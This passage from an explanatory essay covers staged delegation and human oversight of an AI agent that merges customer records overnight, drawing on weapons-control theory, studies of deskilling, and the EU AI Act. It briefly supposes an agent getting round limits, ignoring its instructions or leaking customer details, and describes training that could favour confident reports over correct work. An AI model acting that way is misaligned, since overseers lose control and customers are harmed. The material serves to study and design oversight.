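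A record is also only as reliable as the checking behind it. If she catches half of the failures, 300 apparently clean runs show only that the true failure rate is below about 2%, or below about 7% if she catches 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's approval study did.

### When the old record no longer applies

All these sums hold only if tomorrow's agent is the same one that earned the record. If the company switches to a new model, the record describes the old one. The new model may well be better overall and still make a mistake that the old one never did. New instructions, new tools or a different kind of task can also make the record a poor guide, and a supplier may update a model without the office manager noticing. She should note the model's version and instructions beside each night's result.

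The old record may still be useful. If she thinks each old night is a tenth as informative about the new model as a new night, then 100 clean nights count as 10, and the expected failure rate is 1/12, or about 8%. The "tenth" is her own guess, because she can't learn from the old record how similar the two models are.

Repairing a fault also changes the system. The office manager now requires dates of birth to match. The new rule would have blocked 15 of the 120 finished merges, including all 9 wrong ones, and allowed the other 105, which were all correct. This is a useful check that the rule does what she intended, but she wrote it after seeing those mistakes, so it was bound to do well on them. It could still fail on new records. For example, if staff enter 1 January 1900 for every customer who doesn't give a date of birth, a father and son could have matching dates.

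The 80 merges left over from the night she stopped the agent would be a fairer test, because the new rule wasn't written to fit them.

### Returning authority in stages

She could give the agent its authority back in three stages, starting with work that can't affect a customer:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Move up when | Move down when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts only | Propose merges and draft emails, without changing any record | 300 proposed merges in a row, over at least five nights, are all correct | The agent tries to get round a limit, in which case she suspends it |
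| 2. Merges with review | Merge records after a backup, but only draft emails | 300 merges in a row and 300 drafts in a row are all correct | 3 of the latest 300 merges are wrong |
| 3. Emails | Send up to 10 fixed-text emails a night, for merges that a person has reviewed | She may raise the limit to 40 after 300 correct emails | One email reaches the wrong person |

An agent that is moved down goes back one stage and starts that stage's count again. An agent that discloses one customer's details to another is suspended, whatever its stage. A new model starts at the first stage because its record has just begun.

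In the first stage, a person checks every proposed merge and carries out the correct ones. In the second, a person reviews every merge the next morning. Reviewing 200 merges at half a minute each takes 100 minutes, so the reviewer may be tempted to check only a sample. A random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including a mistake if 10% of the merges are wrong, but only an 18% chance if 1% are, so sampling would catch a large drop in quality sooner than a small one.

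She can tolerate more wrong merges than wrong emails because she can undo a merge. If a single wrong merge sent the agent back a stage, even an agent with a 0.1% error rate would have about an 18% chance of going back after each night of 200 merges. Sending it back only after three wrong merges in 300 avoids this, because an agent with a 0.1% error rate has less than a 1% chance of making at least three mistakes in 300 merges, while one with a 3% error rate almost certainly will.

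The tests for moving up are strict. An agent that gets 0.5% of merges wrong is well within a 1% target, but it has only a 22% chance of getting 300 in a row right. If she thinks this holds back too many good agents, she could allow one mistake in 473 merges and keep the same level of confidence, though she would have to check more merges.

The scheme as a whole is untested, and only parts of it rest on evidence. Mohammadi and colleagues' tests support holding emails until someone or something has checked the work behind them, and an enforced permission limits the agent whether or not it has improved. The figures of 300, 473 and three in 300 come from probability theory and depend on the assumption that mistakes are independent. The 1% target, the five nights, the limit of ten emails and how far the agent drops after a failure are judgements. A hospital, for example, would want a much lower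 target than a shop.

She doesn't have to return all the authority she took away, and might reasonably keep the agent at the second stage permanently. Reading 40 drafts carefully takes about 20 minutes. If 1% of emails would go to the wrong person, letting the agent send them unread would mean 0.4 wrong emails a night on average. If her reading would have caught every one, skipping it would save time only if each wrong email took less than 50 minutes to fix. Tracing the mistake, writing a correction and dealing with the customer's reply could easily take that long, not counting any harm to the customer.

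## Judging whether people still have meaningful control

The office manager will be asleep while the agent uses whatever authority she gives back to it. She wrote its instructions and can switch it off, but someone who understood nothing about the job could do both. People who study autonomous weapons have argued for more than a decade about what else a person needs to be in control, and much of what they say also applies to an agent working on a customer database.

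### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy. Its 2013 briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, argued that putting a person somewhere in the process isn't enough. Somebody who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, doesn't control the weapon in any useful sense. A person who approves an AI agent's every permission prompt without reading it has similarly little control over the agent.

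The paper's main example is a weapon that a commander fires over a chosen area. Its sensors search for a set pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. The commander never picks the target, so her control depends on the pattern, the size of the area and how long the weapon searches. A pattern that is too broad may also match a tractor or a school bus. The office manager has similar control through her matching rule, her list of records and the 7 am expiry of the agent's credential.

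In a later paper, Article 36 (2016) named four elements of control: technology that users can predict and understand, accurate information about the situation, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. It argued that when surroundings are equally complex, a longer operation always means less control, because the situation may change or the commander may change her mind.

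The paper also warned against stretching one decision to cover more and more. Under the law of war, a person is expected to judge each attack, but this achieves little if "an attack" can mean a whole campaign. Delegation to agents could have the same problem. If a person approves "keep the customer records tidy" rather than tonight's list of 200 pairs to merge, that one decision covers whatever the agent finds for as long as it runs.

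### Tracking and tracing

Article 36 left "meaningful" open on purpose, so that governments would have to settle the details. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define it using theories of when people are responsible for their own actions. Someone with a severe phobia may see a good reason to go outside and still be unable to do it, so they lack full control over staying in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, extended this idea to machines and proposed two necessary conditions:

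- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible.

Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. In one example, an image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would therefore have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

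Tracing requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, and blaming someone after an accident doesn't change that.

Neither condition requires constant watching. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when they crash, but they are still responsible because they decided to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that people can control a system from a distance and through earlier decisions. They disagree with critics who say that a person must always decide shortly before each attack, but they also think that following an official procedure isn't enough if the commander doesn't really understand the weapon.

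Their account leaves difficult questions to the people who apply it, including whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is to blame because they control the weapon.

### Testing the overnight job

The office manager wants each customer to have one accurate record. Her first rule matched records that shared contact details, even when they belonged to different people. It failed with the father and son much as the classifier would have failed with a husky in the snow.

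The agent's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this failure. It got 111 of its 120 merges right, but an agent that merged the same 120 pairs without reading them would also have got 111 right. To test tracking, she has to look at the pairs that were really two people and count how many the agent left separate. If it set aside three such pairs and wrongly merged nine, it did what she wanted in only 3 of 12 cases.

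The agent is only part of the system, though. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under control if it had its own lane. Holding the emails as drafts works similarly. The agent may not be able to tell the father from the son, but no email reaches either of them until a person has compared their records.

Holding the drafts also lets the office manager change her mind. If a customer writes at 1 am to ask the company to stop contacting them, she can delete the draft to that customer at 7 am. An agent with permission to send would have sent it, based on what she wanted at 11 pm.

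For tracing, she knows that customers will hold her company responsible, and her in particular if she wrote the rule. But she may not understand the agent. If she doesn't know that the harness may drop an instruction when it summarises a long job, she is overestimating the agent, as the commander overestimates the weapon. The supplier knows about that risk but not about the families in her database. She could learn much of what she is missing by trying the agent on a few difficult pairs before the first night.

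She also has to keep meeting the condition. If she left the company and the job kept running every night under a successor who had never read the instructions, tracing would fail even though the software hadn't changed.

### How oversight can wear down the overseer

The office manager can therefore be in control while she sleeps, but she may find it hard to stay in control for years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent's user has to pursue a goal, approve actions, check results and foresee harm, all at once. The agent produces more than the user can read, so the user takes shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan. The user also gradually loses the skill needed to judge the work, as Bainbridge warned.

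Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed back into the agents. Companies often train and evaluate models using people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed reports over correct work, making the next reviewer's job harder. This last step is a prediction, and they don't offer a measured case of it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas an agent acts, so its user has to keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out. That reply is good for an agent that acts straight away, but weaker for the 40 drafts, which the office manager can judge one at a time when the agent has finished.

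Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The reply is that these would help, but a person needs attention and knowledge to use an explanation, and heavy use of agents may reduce both.

### The evidence on loss of skill

Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Polish study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats the drop as a warning sign rather than proof, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients.

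A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed, and measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
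|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after the removal differed from its starting point by more than chance could explain, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients in the less experienced group. But the trial was too small to be conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations after the removal.

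In both studies, the doctors kept doing the examinations themselves. The office manager stops merging records altogether, so she may lose more than they did.

Experiments on learning also disagree. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and weren't significantly faster. But in a study of 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations when people were later tested without it, and that most of the gain remained a week later.

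How people used the AI may explain the difference. In both studies, those who used it to understand the material tended to do better than those who had it do the work. Participants chose how to use it, though, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked for more explanations. Similarly, in a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's immediate results but lowered their later results without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

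People may also remember less of what an AI produces for them. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students who used AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, compared with 69% for 26 who didn't. Immediately afterwards, only 48% of the AI group accurately recalled a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. Someone who can't remember what a piece of work contained will find it harder to notice an unwanted change, although remembering a line isn't the same as understanding a program.

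None of these studies followed people for a year as they supervised agents working overnight. They suggest the risk is greatest when people hand over the whole task, as they usually do with an overnight job.

### Rules that ask for more than people can do

Lawmakers often respond to risky automation by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some give a person discretion to override the algorithm, and some require oversight to be "meaningful".

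Green argues that none of these works reliably. An official can satisfy the first by rubber-stamping every result. Discretion often makes decisions worse. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention, and London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. None of the policies defined "meaningful" oversight. They typically call for the overseer to understand the algorithm, but in several studies explanations led people to trust the algorithm more even when it was wrong.

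Such rules can also make a poor system look acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. Green points out that if the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the doubts about its accuracy.

Green would require a government agency to publish its case for using an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. An office could do something similar on a small scale by having a colleague test, before the agent's first night, whether the office manager catches wrong drafts. If she missed most of them, the company would need a different safeguard.

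Most of this evidence concerns algorithms that advise people, not agents that act, and some of it is positive. Staff at a child welfare service in Pennsylvania overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green also defines human oversight narrowly, as judgement when a particular decision is made. The argument is therefore strong against having people approve every action, but much weaker against limits that people set beforehand.

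### Blame for the nearest person

When oversight fails, the overseer may take the blame for things they couldn't control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The overseer, as the nearest human, absorbs the blame, but this protects the technology rather than a person.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a key tank, and the indirect reading was wrong. Operators thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe involved, and the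 designers had left out the gauge the operators needed.

Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes. A few well-known accidents can't show how often people are blamed unfairly, but they do show why a name on an approval form isn't enough for tracing. Tracing also requires that the person named understood the system and had a real chance to prevent the harm.

The office manager chose the task and wrote the matching rule, so it is reasonable to hold her responsible for much of what went wrong. It would be less fair to blame a colleague she asked to approve 40 drafts in ten minutes without seeing the original records.

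### Control through limits and the power to intervene

Requiring people to approve actions one by one may not make anyone safer if they are as bad at it as Anthropic's 1,053 testers were. Anthropic's 2026 usage study found that experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene.

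Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells agents and such a rule would make them less convenient. But Willison also doubts that constant approval keeps people safe, and Article 36 treated limits on time and area as a form of control years before coding agents existed.

For this reply to work, several things have to be true of the particular job:

| What has to be true | Emails held as drafts until 7 am | Emails sent overnight |
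|---|---|---|
| The limits hold even if the agent misunderstands | Yes, because its account can't send | Partly, because fixed text limits what a wrong email can reveal |
| Someone learns of a mistake before it is permanent | Yes, if she reads the drafts properly | No, unless an alarm wakes her |
| She can stop the agent in time | Yes | Only for emails it hasn't sent |
| She can still recognise a mistake | Only if she keeps her knowledge of the customers | Only if she keeps her knowledge of the customers |

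She can't intervene while she's asleep, so she has to limit the agent between 11 pm and 7 am to actions she could undo or accept. The version with drafts meets this test for the emails, and the backup meets it for most of the merges.

Anthropic's evidence also comes from work that suits its argument. It estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. In the overnight job, 40 of the 240 actions would be irreversible if the agent sent the emails, about 20 times that share. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare it before releasing it. In fields such as law and medicine, checking the agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so the reply is much weaker there than in software.

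### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, the overseer must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to relying on the system too much, interpret its output, intervene, and override, reverse or disregard that output.

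These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

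Merging customer records in an ordinary office is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the office manager's job. It probably would apply to an agent that sorted job applications overnight and rejected some of them. The article doesn't require approval of every action, and it lets the oversight vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. An employer could therefore argue that firm limits and a morning review are enough.

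That argument is fairly convincing if the agent only ranks the applications and drafts the rejections. If it sends rejections at 3 am, nobody can override a decision before the applicant reads it, and withdrawing the rejection later doesn't fully undo it. An employer who relied on a stop button would also have to show that someone was awake to press it. No court has yet decided how the article applies to such a case.

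The duty to stay alert to over-reliance is the hardest to meet. Green cites research in which people kept deferring to automation even after training and explicit instructions to check it. A company could give its overseers every ability on the list, and they might still approve nearly everything.

### Which remedies might help

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to support overseers, including rotation, planted errors and regular practice without the agent. Each has a plausible basis in research on attention and skill, but they don't report trials showing that any of these methods keeps people effective at overseeing agents.

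**Rotating reviewers** should reduce tiredness, but it can't do much about mistakes people make even when fresh, as Anthropic's testers often did. A new reviewer may also lack knowledge the last one had, such as which families share an address.

A company can use **planted errors** to measure reviewers' attention, and can give a reviewer who misses one a break or more training. This works even when reviewers don't realise that their judgement is slipping. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to evaluate staff.

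**Practice without the agent** addresses loss of skill. The office manager could practice by judging each customer's records before she sees the agent's draft, and each disagreement would reveal a mistake by one of them. She should add some difficult pairs, because obvious duplicates would teach her very little.

**Handing tasks back to people** would make such practice automatic. The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork* reports that Google DeepMind's researchers, in their proposal for intelligent delegation, want systems to occasionally give people work that an agent could do, so that those people keep their skills. If the system handed back only easy tasks, people would get no practice at the rare cases where they most need to step in. Busy staff might also resent the work, or quietly give it to another AI.

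Practice seems the most useful of these for a small office, because it takes few resources and also tests the agent. None of them would make it safe to let an agent send emails at 3 am that nobody could take back.

### Questions for judging a deployment

A customer, an auditor, a new manager or another outsider could ask the following questions. The answers should come from records and tests, because people may not carry out the oversight described in a written policy.

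1. What is the worst thing the agent could do before a person next looks at its work, and could anyone undo it?
2. Which limits would still hold if the agent misread or ignored its instructions?
3. In the cases where the usual action would have been wrong, how often did the agent do something else?
4. Who understands the agent and accepts responsibility for it, and can that person correctly predict what it will do with three difficult cases?
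5. What share of planted errors did the reviewers catch last month, and when did they last do the task without the agent?
6. When did somebody last test the stop, and how long did it take for everything to halt, including commands and sub-agents that were already running?
7. How can someone the agent has harmed challenge what it did, and who has the authority to put it right? Shi and DiFranzo found a clear answer to the first part in only one of 63 public documents about agents, so an outsider will probably have to ask the company directly.
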